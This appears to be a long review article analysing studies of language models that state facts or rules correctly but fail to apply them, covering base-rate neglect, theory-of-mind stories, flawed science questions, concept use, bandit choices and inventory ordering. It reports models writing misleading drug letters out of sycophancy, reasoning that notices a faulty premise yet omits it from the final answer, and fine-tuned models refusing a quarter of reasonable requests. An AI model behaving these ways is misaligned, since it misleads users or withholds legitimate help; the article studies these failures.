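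Most of the correction for the computer-science stereotype was an increase, from 78% to 95%. GPT-4o had been underconfident when the base rate and the description agreed, because it neglected the base rate.

Li and Rui's explanation is that the new wording led GPT-4o to work through Bayes' rule step by step. Since the question doesn't state how well the description fits each group, GPT-4o had to estimate that itself, and its estimates were consistent. It could do everything the task required, but didn't do so when it was only asked for a probability. The evidence is narrow because Li and Rui used one description per type, made the stereotypes as extreme as they could, and reported the effect of the new wording only for GPT-4o.

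### When the model has to supply the base rate

The third test uses the design of the Tom W. study, except that the same model answers the questions about base rates, similarity and probability. Li and Rui gave it to five models, with three fields: agricultural and veterinary science, business administration and computer science.

The other four models judged Adam much as GPT-4o did. They estimated that 2–5% of students study agricultural and veterinary science, but gave Adam a 53–76% probability of studying it. In all five models, the judged probabilities correlated positively with similarity (rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.94) and negatively with the base rates (−0.84 to −0.90).

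Li and Rui wrote the sketch to fit the smallest of the three fields, so the negative correlations are weak evidence of neglect for the same reason as in the Tom W. study. Each correlation is also based on only 12 averages.

More tellingly, the answers don't behave like probabilities. When Li and Rui asked about all three fields at once, GPT-4 Turbo's average answers added up to 115%, Mistral Large's to 109% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's to 107%, even though the question said that there are other fields. Similarity ratings can add up to any total, so we would expect this if the models were rating how well Adam fits each field. GPT-4 Turbo also put computer science at 30% when the question mentioned only that field, but at 58% when the question also mentioned business administration.

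### Was the description of Adam informative?

Li and Rui also argue that the sketch gave almost no information about Adam's field, so that the right answers were the base rates. They had added details to make it representative of one field without being diagnostic of it. To check, they asked the models for the two probabilities whose ratio is the diagnosticity: how likely the sketch was to be about Adam if he was in the field, and how likely if he was in a different one. When agricultural and veterinary science was the only field in the question, GPT-4o's averages were 81% and 75%, a ratio of about 1.1. For this field, the ratios for all five models were between 0.98 and 1.15.

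But these estimates can't all be right, because they imply different overall probabilities for the same sketch. Each overall probability follows from the base rate and the two conditional probabilities for that field. For agricultural and veterinary science, GPT-4o's figures give 2% × 81% + 98% × 75%, or 75%. Its figures give 16% for business administration and 32% for computer science.

GPT-4o's estimates for "a different field" were high when the named field suited Adam and low when it didn't. It seems to have rated how well Adam fit the named field both times, largely overlooking the word "different". If so, the ratio would be near 1 for almost any description, however informative. The question was also confusing because it asked how likely the sketch was to be about Adam, instead of what share of students would fit it.

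One can avoid the suspect estimates by comparing two fields directly:

odds of field A against field B = (base rate of A ÷ base rate of B) × (probability of the sketch in A ÷ probability of the sketch in B)

When the question covered all three fields, GPT-4o put 4% of students in agricultural and veterinary science and 20% in business administration. It estimated a 75% probability that the sketch would fit a student in the first field and 14% for a student in the second. The sketch favours agricultural and veterinary science by 5.4 to 1, while the base rates favour business by 5 to 1, so Adam should be about equally likely to be in either field. But GPT-4o answered 62% and 9%, which makes agricultural and veterinary science about seven times as likely.

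The comparison with computer science gives a similar result. By GPT-4o's own estimates, Adam should be 0.6 times as likely to be in agricultural and veterinary science as in computer science, but its answers imply a ratio of 2.6. Without the base rates, the two comparisons would give ratios of 5.4 and 1.9, which are much closer to GPT-4o's answers. So Li and Rui were probably wrong that the description was uninformative, but GPT-4o did neglect base rates that it could state.

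### Why was "compute" not enough for Adam?

The wording that fixed GPT-4o's answers about Jason did little to improve its answers about Adam. Li and Rui tried four new versions of the question. The first asked for the "posterior conditional probability", the second asked GPT-4o to compute it, and the third told it to use Bayes' rule and defined the symbols. GPT-4o's average answers for agricultural and veterinary science still ranged from 59% to 79%. It mentioned Bayes' rule but continued to base its answers on Adam's resemblance to students in the field.

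In the fourth version, GPT-4o had to estimate the base rate and both conditional probabilities and then combine them. This time it did the calculation step by step, and the averages fell to between 26% and 42%.

That was still too high, because GPT-4o now used the wrong base rate. In separate conversations it had put the field at 2–4% of students, but in these calculations it used figures between 10% and 30%. If it started from 20% and arrived at 35%, for example, the same evidence would have taken it from 3% to about 6%. So getting the model to apply Bayes' rule exposed a second failure: it didn't recall the right figure while judging Adam.

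It isn't clear why the figure rose. GPT-4o had already read the sketch of Adam when it wrote the figure down, and the sketch may have pushed its estimate up. If so, the supposed base rate already included some of the evidence, and GPT-4o counted that evidence twice in its calculation. One could test this by asking for the same base rate after a sketch of someone who clearly belongs in another field.

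Li and Rui recommend putting base rates in the prompt, since models struggle to recall them. The model would then not need to recall the base rate, but the answers about Jason show that stating it isn't enough if the model doesn't calculate with it. Jhang's results don't settle how the models of late 2026 would judge Jason or Adam, because the problems about Jason and Adam state every number.

### Do reminders help?

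A reminder might be enough if a model has the knowledge but fails to apply it. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Will the Real Linda Please Stand up...to Large Language Models?*, tested this with statistical principles instead of facts about the world. A direct question might ask whether one event is more probable than that event together with another, and the matching application question would make the same comparison about a character named Linda. The 202 application questions, called ReHeAT, cover six errors linked to representativeness, including base-rate neglect. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 70B did well on the direct questions but answered only 15–35% of the application questions correctly.

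A general hint to use existing knowledge raised accuracy by 0.5 to 5.4 percentage points. Hints tailored to each type of error raised it by 3.9 to 15.3 points, with the largest gain for GPT-4, which went from 31% to 47%. But a tailored hint points to the relevant principle, so the general hint is the better test of whether the models only needed reminding, and it helped little. These results combine all six types of error, and the models generally did better on questions about base rates than on those like the Linda problem.

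The scores are an uncertain measure of how well the models reasoned. GPT-4 often reasoned correctly but asked for more information instead of choosing an answer, which Wang and colleagues marked as wrong. Other answers were correct, but the reasoning behind them was wrong. One question describes a city where most people cycle and a few drive, and says that drivers tend to care more about the environment. It then asks whether a resident who cares about the environment is more likely to drive or to cycle. The expected answer is to cycle, because cyclists are the majority. Most of the models gave that answer without using the base rate. They reasoned that cyclists care more about the environment, which is the opposite of what the question says.

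Warning models about bias can even make them less accurate. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B on several kinds of judgment and found that instructions meant to reduce bias lowered accuracy by 4.4 points. Its category of judgment biases combines base-rate neglect with anchoring (being swayed by an irrelevant number), sunk costs and a preference for the status quo, so the figure may not hold for base rates alone.

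Huang and colleagues also trained probes on the two models with open weights, Llama and Qwen. For judgment biases, the probes were 99.8% accurate at distinguishing prompts that encouraged a mental shortcut from prompts that discouraged it. This shows that the activations reflect which instruction the models received, but not that they contain a representation of base-rate neglect. The prompt meant to reduce bias also told the models that similar past cases do not reliably predict what will happen, which is poor advice for avoiding base-rate neglect.

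The researchers then used the difference between the two kinds of prompt to alter the models' activations, a technique called steering. This reduced biased judgments by 28%, but did only 1.6% better than altering the activations in random directions. In Qwen, steering to reduce judgment biases also lowered scores on tests of other abilities by 19 points.

Bini and colleagues got a modest improvement by telling models to think of themselves as rational investors, but combining this instruction with further useful information didn't reduce bias. The most effective change in any of these studies was using the word "compute", which doesn't mention bias but helped because it got GPT-4o to do the calculation.

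### Do models condemn people who use base rates?

Models may also treat a base rate differently when another person uses it. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, repeated experiments that Cao and colleagues had done with people in 2019. Participants imagined a man and a woman at a hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse. They estimated how likely the man was to be the doctor, before and after learning that the man, or in other cases the woman, had performed surgery. They also estimated what share of doctors and what share of nurses perform surgery. Their updated answers were close to what Bayes' rule gives from their other estimates.

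But people disapproved of someone else who seemed to reason the same way. In another experiment, both the man and the woman had performed surgery, and a "Person X" said that the man was more likely to be a doctor. About 93% of participants said the two were equally likely, and on average they rated Person X's statement as unfair, unjust, inaccurate and unintelligent. Cao and colleagues called this Bayesian hypocrisy.

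Vitali and Banaji gave the same tasks to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models' answers to the first task were also near the Bayesian ones. The researchers then tested whether each model would contradict itself within one conversation. They asked it to judge whether someone who had talked to air traffic control was a pilot or a flight attendant, and later to rate Person X. On scales from 1 to 7, people's median ratings were 3 to 4, GPT-4o's were 2 and Claude's were 1. When the models were given imaginary money to share, Claude typically gave nothing to Person X and 15 cents to someone who said the man and woman were equally likely to be doctors. GPT-4o gave nearly the same amount to both.

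The first task barely tests whether the models use base rates, however. In 99–100% of trials, they said that 0% of nurses perform surgery. GPT-4o's median estimate that the man was the doctor was 73%, so once he has performed surgery, the odds are:

(73 ÷ 27) × (share of doctors who perform surgery ÷ share of nurses who do)

Dividing by zero makes the odds infinite, so the probability is 100%. If the woman performed surgery, the first fraction becomes 27 ÷ 73, but the answer is still 100%, as it would be for any base rate above zero. Even if the models had estimated that 30% of doctors and 1% of nurses perform surgery, the answers would have been 99% for the man and 92% for the woman, so a model that ignored gender would still have come close. The pilot task has the same flaw, because in at least 95% of trials the models' estimates implied that no flight attendant ever talks to air traffic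 control.

In this task, Claude could state that nurses never perform surgery regardless of question order, but it used this fact fully only when it had already stated it in the conversation. When Claude first estimated how many nurses perform surgery, it then put the probability that the surgeon was the doctor at 100% in all 210 trials. When it made that estimate last, its median probability for the doctor was 95%.

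The zeros also weaken the charge of hypocrisy. Many of Cao and colleagues' participants thought that some nurses perform surgery. Given that belief, a man who has performed surgery is slightly more likely to be a doctor than a woman who has, so Person X is right. By the models' own estimates, anyone who has performed surgery is a doctor, so the man and the woman are equally likely to be doctors, as both models said in every trial, and Person X is wrong. This could justify the low ratings for accuracy, though hardly those for fairness. The charge would still apply wherever a model's own answers were below 100% and higher for men than for women.

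Cao and colleagues' original experiment included a better test, which Vitali and Banaji didn't use. Some participants learned that the person had performed CPR, which both doctors and nurses do. If both are equally likely to do it, knowing this doesn't help tell which one the person is, and the answer should stay at the base rate. For GPT-4o, that would be about 73% for the man and 27% for the woman, and a model that ignored the base rate would be easy to identify.

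## Do models apply other facts they know when they judge people, questions and claims?

Models might neglect base rates because they reason poorly about probability, or because of a more general failure to use facts they know. Tests that need no arithmetic help distinguish these explanations. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know, believe and want. A 2026 revision covers 21 models, the newest being OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025.

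### Mary and the mouldy crisps

In one story, Mary picks up a can of Pringles with mouldy crisps in it in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The researchers asked three questions. Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould? And if she paid, was that reasonable? The right answers are that she isn't aware, that she will pay, and that paying was reasonable. The second and third answers depend on the first. The story leaves out the fact that the can is opaque, as well as words like "see" and "notice" that would draw attention to what Mary knows.

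The full set has 1,147 two-sentence stories covering ten kinds of hidden fact, such as a defect in second-hand goods or cheating on another floor. Language models wrote 3,600 drafts, and the researchers kept those that all three human checkers approved. The table gives the percentage of right answers for seven of the models. Each question has two options, so guessing would get 50%.

| Model | What the person knows | What they will do | Whether it was reasonable |
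|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 97.8 | 58.2 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1 | 98.6 | 58.8 | 32.5 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |

In at least 34% of the stories, therefore, GPT-5 was right about what the person knew but wrong about what they would do. For the question about reasonableness, the figure is at least 58%.

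The last four models in the table are reasoning models, and as a group they did better on the question about reasonableness. But more reasoning wasn't enough by itself. Raising o1's reasoning effort increased its scores on the two applied questions by about one point each, and the older o1-preview did much better on both than either o1 or GPT-5.

The exact figures depend on the test setup. In October 2026, Saxena and colleagues used the same stories to test whether they could close the gap in three small models. Llama-3.1-8B judged 26.2% of the acts correctly in their setup, compared with 54.6% in Gu and colleagues' setup.

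### What does a score of 10% mean?

A model that guessed whether Mary's act was reasonable would score about 50%, as the very small Llama 3.2 1B and 3B did. Llama 3.1 405B scored 10%. It answered "not reasonable" nine times out of ten, so it was consistently following some rule.

The most obvious explanation is that the model judged Mary by the mould, which had just come up in the story and makes buying the crisps a bad idea. If so, the model did use a fact from the story, but one that Mary didn't know. This resembles GPT-4o's answer about Adam, in which the description in the question outweighed a base rate that the question didn't mention.

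The test can't establish this, because in every story the person is unaware of the problem and the act is reasonable, so the right answers never change. A model that tended to call any questionable-looking behaviour unreasonable would get the same low score without considering the mould. A model that always answered "no" to the first question would score 100% on it. Llama 3.2 1B scored 91.8% on that question, while the larger Llama 3.2 3B scored 62.1%. The smaller model's higher score seems more likely to come from a habit of answering "no" than from a better understanding of what other people know.

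Gu and colleagues say they used only unaware characters because, when a character knows the truth, a model can predict the behaviour correctly without considering what the character knows. That is a good reason not to use stories with aware characters to measure theory of mind, but they would still be useful as a control. If Mary could see the mould through a clear bag and paid anyway, a model with a fixed habit would judge her the same way as when she couldn't see it.

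### Was it reasonable to pay?

The word "reasonable" can be read in two ways. Paying for the crisps was reasonable given what Mary knew, but someone might call it unreasonable because there was a good reason, unknown to her, not to pay. A model using the second reading would seem to fail to account for Mary's ignorance, even if it was only interpreting the question differently.

To check the wording, the researchers tried several other versions with Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some asked whether the act was wrong, and others replaced "not reasonable" with a word like "irresponsible". None of the models scored above 30% on any version. But the wording may still explain the low scores, because none of the versions asked whether the act was reasonable given what the person knew. The question also contrasted paying for the crisps, which Mary did, with reporting the mould, which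 she didn't. Some versions had her "choose" to pay instead of reporting it. People don't usually describe someone as choosing not to report something they have never heard of, so the wording suggests that Mary knew about the mould.

Some of the models' answers fit the second reading well. Models were unusually good at predicting behaviour in stories about health products. In one, a sports therapist praises a recovery cream to an athlete while knowing that it contains a banned substance. Models tended to predict, correctly, that the athlete would buy the cream, and then to judge that buying it was not reasonable. A model that predicts the purchase has presumably taken the athlete's ignorance into account, so it would be odd for it not to do so on the next question. The judgment makes more sense if the model took that question to be about whether the purchase was a good idea.

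The question about behaviour is therefore better evidence of a gap. What Mary will do next depends on what she believes, however one judges her conduct, and GPT-5 also got this question wrong more than a third of the time. The three people who checked each story had also confirmed that the expected action was likely only if the person was unaware, though they were not asked whether the action was reasonable.

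Gu and colleagues compared the models with people on all three questions, using 50 of the stories and one human answer to each question about each story. People's accuracy fell much less than the models' from the first question to the other two, which is some evidence that the intended reading of "reasonable" is the natural one. But with only 50 answers per question, the margin of error is around 8 points for a score of 90% and 14 points for a score of 50%. This is precise enough to show that people don't score 10%, but not to show much about smaller differences.

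### Which hints helped?

The researchers then tried several ways to help three models. They added a reminder to the prompt, containing the first question and the model's own answer. They also tried a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the question. In other tests they asked for a chain of thought, either with a general instruction to think step by step or with an added instruction to consider what each person is aware of. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

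| Help | Behaviour: GPT-4o | Behaviour: Llama 405B | Behaviour: Claude 3.5 | Reasonable: GPT-4o | Reasonable: Llama 405B | Reasonable: Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5 | 58.2 | 67.0 | 15.3 | 10.0 | 24.9 |
| System prompt: consider mental states | 47.3 | 64.5 | 68.9 | 14.9 | 9.9 | 27.1 |
| System prompt: also consider awareness | 68.6 | 83.3 | 88.9 | 20.5 | 15.4 | 52.2 |
| Chain of thought, general | 62.8 | 57.2 | 77.2 | 39.2 | 35.2 | 39.4 |
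| Reminder of the model's own answer | 82.8 | 89.5 | 96.9 | 42.2 | 25.8 | 84.1 |
| Chain of thought about awareness | 87.4 | 87.5 | 92.7 | 86.7 | 79.9 | 77.8 |
| Chain of thought about awareness, plus reminder | 93.5 | 94.9 | 96.9 | 94.7 | 90.7 | 96.5 |

The reminder only repeated what the model had already stated in another conversation, yet it raised the behaviour scores by about 30 points. So the models could mostly work out what an unaware person would do, but often didn't take the person's ignorance into account when the question didn't mention it.

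General advice helped much less. The system prompt telling the models to consider the mental states of everyone involved hardly changed anything. With a general chain of thought, the models didn't always consider what the characters knew. In one story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and her neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox to the community garden. GPT-4o reasoned step by step that the toolbox contained a dangerous snake, that the neighbour would want to stay safe, and that he or she would therefore call animal control. When told to think about awareness, it wrote that the neighbour didn't know about the snake and would probably offer to help. This also makes it unlikely that GPT-4o's high score on the first question was only a habit of saying "no".

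The results on reasonableness are harder to interpret. Llama 405B scored only 25.8% even with the reminder, so failing to recall the fact was not the whole problem. It may have given Mary's ignorance too little weight, or it may still have taken the question to be about whether buying mouldy crisps is a good idea. The instruction to think about awareness raised its score to 79.9%, but that instruction both brings up the relevant fact and hints at which meaning of "reasonable" the researchers intend.

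Even with the best instructions, some answers were wrong according to the answer key but defensible. In one such case, William has an infected spider bite on his stomach, and a coworker invites him to a volleyball tournament and expects him to accept enthusiastically. After thinking about awareness, Claude 3.5 Sonnet noted that the coworker might not know about the bite, but said it was unreasonable to expect enthusiasm without allowing that William might have a reason to decline.

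### Questions with a flaw in them

A similar gap appears when models judge questions. In *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning*, Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues (2026) introduced FaultyScience, a collection of more than 15,000 flawed science questions they gathered from about 100 students. The flaws include contradictions, false premises and missing information. The test set has 1,000 questions, 125 from each of eight subjects, all of which two annotators had independently marked as unanswerable.

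In one question, a classifier is tested on equal numbers of positive and negative cases. Its accuracy is 95%, its precision (the share of its positive calls that are right) is 90% and its recall (the share of positive cases it finds) is 85%. The task is to calculate the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. GPT-4 calculated 0.874. When the researchers asked whether the question had a problem, GPT-4 correctly replied that the three figures couldn't all be true. Out of 100 positive and 100 negative cases, such a classifier would find 85 of the positives and wrongly flag about 9 of the negatives, so its accuracy would be about 88%.

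The researchers presented the questions in three ways. They asked the model to answer, asked it to answer or explain any problem with the question that prevented an answer, or asked it directly whether the question had a problem. The table shows the percentage of flawed questions that each model recognised.

| Model | Asked to answer | Asked to answer, with a hint | Asked whether there is a flaw |
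|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 34.9 | 48.6 | 88.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 10.8 | 40.1 | 95.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.0 | 24.5 | 90.8 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 10.2 | 27.8 | 75.2 |

Ahn and colleagues also compared 646 pairs of replies in which GPT-4 recognised a question's flaw when asked about it but answered the question anyway when asked to answer. In about 35% of the pairs, GPT-4 did the arithmetic without checking whether the situation was possible. In one question, Jake took 561 club cards from decks containing 543 and put 111 back, and GPT-4 calculated that 93 were left. In about 25%, it answered the part of the question that it could answer. Another question included the false claim that quenching and tempering are the same process and then asked how enthalpy matters in metallurgy, and GPT-4 explained enthalpy without mentioning the error. In about 12%, the question made little sense, and GPT-4 gave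 a general answer that sounded helpful.

### Would the models call a sound question flawed?

The high figures in the last column could mean that the models recognise flaws, or that they tend to say "yes" when asked whether a question has a problem. The test included no sound questions, so its results can't show which explanation is correct.

One can still work out how strong such a habit would have to be to explain the gap. Suppose that when a model doesn't see a flaw in a flawed question, it calls the question flawed as often as it would a sound one. Then:

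share of flaws recognised = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (1 − false-alarm rate)

If GPT-4 called half of all sound questions flawed, it would have recognised about 76% of the flaws instead of 88%. That figure would fall to 34.9% only if GPT-4 called about 82% of sound questions flawed, and Qwen2.5-72B's would fall to 10.8% only if it called about 94% of them flawed. Those rates would be extraordinarily high, so the gap is probably real, but it could be much smaller than it appears in the table.

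It is also easier to say that a question is flawed than to find the flaw. In one example, GPT-4 was given a question about the uses of synclines, described as the folded rock layers "where geologists look for oil". Synclines are downward folds, but oil typically collects in upward folds, called anticlines. When asked directly about the question, GPT-4 objected only that its grammar was confusing. When asked to answer it, GPT-4 said that oil and gas accumulate in synclines. GPT-4 may not have known that oil typically collects in anticlines, or may not have thought of it in either case.

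The low figures in the first column are questionable too, because a reply counted as a success only if it recognised the flaw and didn't go on to answer a corrected version of the question. A model that pointed out the mistake and then answered what the student probably meant would fail, though many teachers would respond that way. Some of the replies counted as failures are also sensible. One question gives the wrong accuracy, but the F1 score depends only on precision and recall, so 0.874 still follows from the figures given. Another asks how many swimming pools a giraffe's drinking water would fill in ten years. The model stated that it was assuming a pool of 200,000 litres and did the sum, which seems better than refusing.

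A reasoning model's written reasoning can show more directly whether it noticed a problem. *RPCBench* (2026) gave seven such models requests for recommendations based on faulty premises. When a model's reasoning identified the faulty premise, its final answer didn't mention it 27% of the time (6,625 responses).

### Training a model to check first

Ahn and colleagues tried to close the gap by training Qwen2.5-72B on its own outputs, a method they call self-distillation. For each of about 14,400 flawed questions, they collected the model's ordinary answer and its diagnosis of the flaw. They put a marker at the start of each reply to show which kind it was, and trained the model to produce the marker and then the matching reply, so that it would choose whether to answer or object before writing anything else. A single marker would have little effect on training next to hundreds of words of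 text, so they gave it a separate term in the training objective.

After this training, Qwen recognised 67.8% of the flawed questions without a hint, up from 10.8%. When trained on GPT's outputs instead, it recognised only 42.7%. The self-trained model had no outside teacher, so its improvement supports the claim that Qwen already had much of the knowledge it needed.

It is less clear that the training taught Qwen when to object. Every training question was flawed and came with both a diagnosis, weighted 1, and an answer, weighted 0.6. Under those weights, the model minimises its error on the marker by starting with a diagnosis 62.5% of the time (1/1.6), whatever the question. So nothing in the training examples indicated which questions deserved an answer. The model could become much better at objecting to flawed questions just by objecting more often.

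Some indirect evidence suggests that it didn't object to everything. Ahn and colleagues also gave the version trained on GPT's outputs two standard tests with sound questions, one about causation and the other GPQA, a set of hard science problems. That version began with the marker for a diagnosis on 54% of the flawed questions, 32% of the causation questions and 20% of the GPQA questions. On GPQA, it always went on to give an ordinary answer. The self-trained model's accuracy on GPQA barely changed, from 34.2% to 33.9%. But GPQA has four options per question, so both scores are not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and a multiple-choice test gives a model little opportunity to object to the question.

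The trained model still tended to pick the nearest option when none was right. For example, when asked how many electrons an atom has if its first two levels are full, it chose 6 from the options 2, 4 and 6. Ahn and colleagues list the correct answer as 8, but it is 10 (two in the first level and eight in the second), so the people who marked the questions could also make mistakes.

### Defining a concept and using it

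A model often needs only one fact to spot a flaw, but to use a concept such as a haiku or a sunk cost, it has to apply a rule to a new case. Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to say whether an example fitted the concept, produce an example that met certain conditions, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit.

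When a model had defined a concept correctly, it still got a little over a quarter of the classifications wrong, along with 40% of the generated examples and 40% of the edits. In one case, GPT-4o explained correctly that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When it was asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it supplied a word that didn't rhyme, and when asked whether the word rhymed, it said that it didn't.

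Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of Russian legend. They argue that teachers can test a student with a few questions because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get both the definition and every haiku wrong in the same way. A correct definition therefore rules out most human misunderstandings. If models can define a concept perfectly and still misuse it in ways that people wouldn't, passing an exam designed for people is much weaker evidence that models can use what they know.

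The researchers then tested whether the models had a consistent but mistaken idea of each concept or contradicted themselves. They had each model write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate conversation whether the result fitted the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 31%, and the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 only about 2%. Yet DeepSeek-R1 got 52% of the edits wrong, tied for the worst result of any model. Contradictory ideas of the concepts therefore can't explain most of its mistakes, though Mancoridis and colleagues suggest this explanation for models in general.

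In another test, the models wrote and answered new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, and then graded their own answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly worked out that two people were third cousins if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers, but then marked this answer wrong. The models' grades were inconsistent with their answers about 31% of the time on average. The study doubles this to correct for guessing and reports 62% as a lower bound on the failure rate. But the evidence supports only 31% as a lower bound, because each inconsistency shows that the model made at least one mistake, in answering or in grading, and doubling the number doesn't reveal more mistakes.

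The study's main weakness is that it didn't measure how well people do on the same tasks. The argument depends on the claim that people who can define a concept can also use it, and Mancoridis and colleagues support this with examples of mistakes they think no such person would make. Some of the tasks look hard for anyone. One was to come up with a scenario that illustrates two psychological biases while avoiding a third, and another was to construct a three-by-three game with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. Plenty of economics students could define Pareto optimality and still get the second task wrong. The researchers themselves also graded the definitions, and they took the right answers about biases from a majority vote of psychologists reading Reddit posts.

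To check whether giving a definition was too easy a test of knowledge, the researchers simulated a stricter test, in which a model also had to classify several examples correctly to count as knowing the concept. Models that passed did only modestly better on further examples.

### Two names for one drug

Many drugs have both a brand name and a generic name. Acetaminophen, for example, is the generic name of Tylenol. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, chose 50 drugs, from very common to fairly rare, and asked five models to write a letter for each, persuading people that the brand-name drug had new side effects and that they should take the generic one instead. This advice makes no sense, because the two are the same drug.

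GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini wrote all 50 letters, and Llama 3 8B wrote 47. Llama 3 70B refused the most requests, but only 21.

GPT-4o and GPT-4 refused far more requests (31 and 32 of the 50) when the prompt told them that they could refuse, but this had little effect on the Llama models. When the prompt also told the models to recall how the two names were related, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each refused 47 requests and gave the right reason. Llama 3 70B refused 46. Llama 3 8B also refused many more than before, but mostly without explaining that the two names referred to the same drug.

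Chen and colleagues describe the original behaviour as sycophancy, which means going along with a user at the expense of accuracy. The effect of permitting the models to refuse supports this description. Permission doesn't teach a model anything about drugs, so GPT-4 and GPT-4o must already have been able to use the fact in many of the cases where they wrote the letter. The study is therefore weaker evidence about judgment than the stories about Mary, because nobody asked the models whether the advice was sound, and a person who writes a misleading letter on request may know that it is misleading.

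The study also relies on earlier work by the same group, which found that the models could match brand and generic names almost perfectly, to claim that they knew the names. That makes ignorance an unlikely explanation for 50 letters out of 50, but the researchers did not pair each letter with a direct question about the same drug. The request is also not quite as illogical as they suggest, because a problem could affect only the brand-name or only the generic version. The two share an active ingredient but can differ in their other ingredients and in where they are made.

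Chen and colleagues then trained GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B on 300 examples of well-explained refusals. On 100 requests about cancer drugs that were not in the training data, GPT-4o mini's refusals rose from 12 to 100 and Llama 3 8B's from 30 to 99. The training also carried over to singers, writers with pen names and places with two names. But GPT-4o mini gave the right reason in only 79 of its refusals and Llama 3 8B in 70, so the models may have improved partly by learning to refuse requests of this form rather than by using the fact.

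A check with 20 reasonable requests, half of them based on real drug recalls, gave a similar result. The trained GPT-4o mini carried out 15 and Llama 3 8B carried out 12. Chen and colleagues conclude that the training did not lead to over-rejection, because the models still complied with most of the requests and explained their refusals. But refusing a quarter or more of reasonable requests is a new problem, and the explanation given was that the request might be unrealistic.

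## Do models act on the conclusions they reach?

In the stories about Mary and in the flawed science questions, models usually stated a fact in one conversation and failed to apply it in another, where the question didn't mention it. That omission can't explain the failure when a model writes down the right choice and then makes a different one a few lines later. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) found that a model did this most of the time.

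### Pressing the wrong button

Their task was a multi-armed bandit, in which a player chooses among several buttons that each give a random reward around an unknown average. The player has a limited number of presses and has to divide them between learning what the buttons give and pressing the best one found so far. In one example with five buttons, red has given 0.5, green 0.3 and then 0.24, blue 0.1 and orange −0.5, and the player hasn't tried yellow.

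A greedy player presses red again. A player using a standard method, upper confidence bound, scores each button by its average payout so far plus a bonus for uncertainty. The bonus shrinks as the player presses that button more often, so the player tries untested buttons first and presses yellow.

The researchers told Gemma 2 27B, a mid-sized Google model from 2024, to write out this method, calculate the values and act on them. It played 64 games of 50 presses each. Its calculations gave the right button the highest value 87% of the time. But after these correct calculations, it pressed that button only 21% of the time. It pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried 58% of the time, and some other button the remaining 21%.

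These figures count one kind of mistake repeatedly. The greedy choice differs from the right one only while some button is still untried, so a model that never tries yellow makes the same mistake at every press. When Schmied and colleagues had the player try every button at the start, Gemma 2 27B did almost as well as the standard method. Its main difficulty was therefore choosing an untried button, even when it had calculated that it should.

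Small models that search scientific papers can get stuck in a similar way. *PaperGuide* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes models that correctly work out that the answer is in another section but keep repeating the same search. The researchers trained two small models to write a plan and then follow it. A score combining accuracy with the number of steps rose by 3–6%, but it doesn't show how often a model departs from a correct plan.

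### Did the model not know, or not act?

Unlike in a bandit problem, where a formula gives the right choice, the right choice in most work depends on conditions that nobody can observe directly. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) had models order stock for an electronics importer over 26 simulated weeks. Demand, supplier reliability, freight prices, port congestion, product quality and the state of the Suez Canal all changed, but the models saw only signs of these changes, such as how long ships were waiting at the port. They had to write down their reasons with each order. Sea freight took at least three weeks and cost $4 a unit, air freight took one week and cost $15 a unit, and each unit of unmet demand cost $20.

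Researchers often judge a model's decisions against an oracle, a program that shows how well one could do. If the oracle has data showing that the port is congested and the model doesn't, the difference between their costs comes partly from the missing data and partly from the model ordering badly given the information it has. The total difference doesn't show how much each contributes.

Deb and Krishnan gave their oracle only the weekly report that the model received. It uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each hidden condition, simulates about 200 possible futures and takes whichever action on a short list costs least across them. They also ran a simple rule that tops up the stock to a fixed level and ignores every sign of trouble. A model's skill is then:

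(cost of the simple rule − cost of the model) ÷ (cost of the simple rule − cost of the oracle)

A skill of 0 means the model did no better than the simple rule, and a skill of 1 means it matched the oracle. In one game, the simple rule's costs were $9,101, the oracle's were $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5's were $8,539, so Claude Sonnet 5's skill was 0.26. The table gives the results for 50 games per model.

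| Model | Disruptions noticed | Average skill | Games cheaper than the simple rule | Weeks out of stock, disruption noticed | Weeks out of stock, disruption missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 42 | 26% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 40 | 34% | 19% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 21 | 24% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 28 | 26% | 11% |

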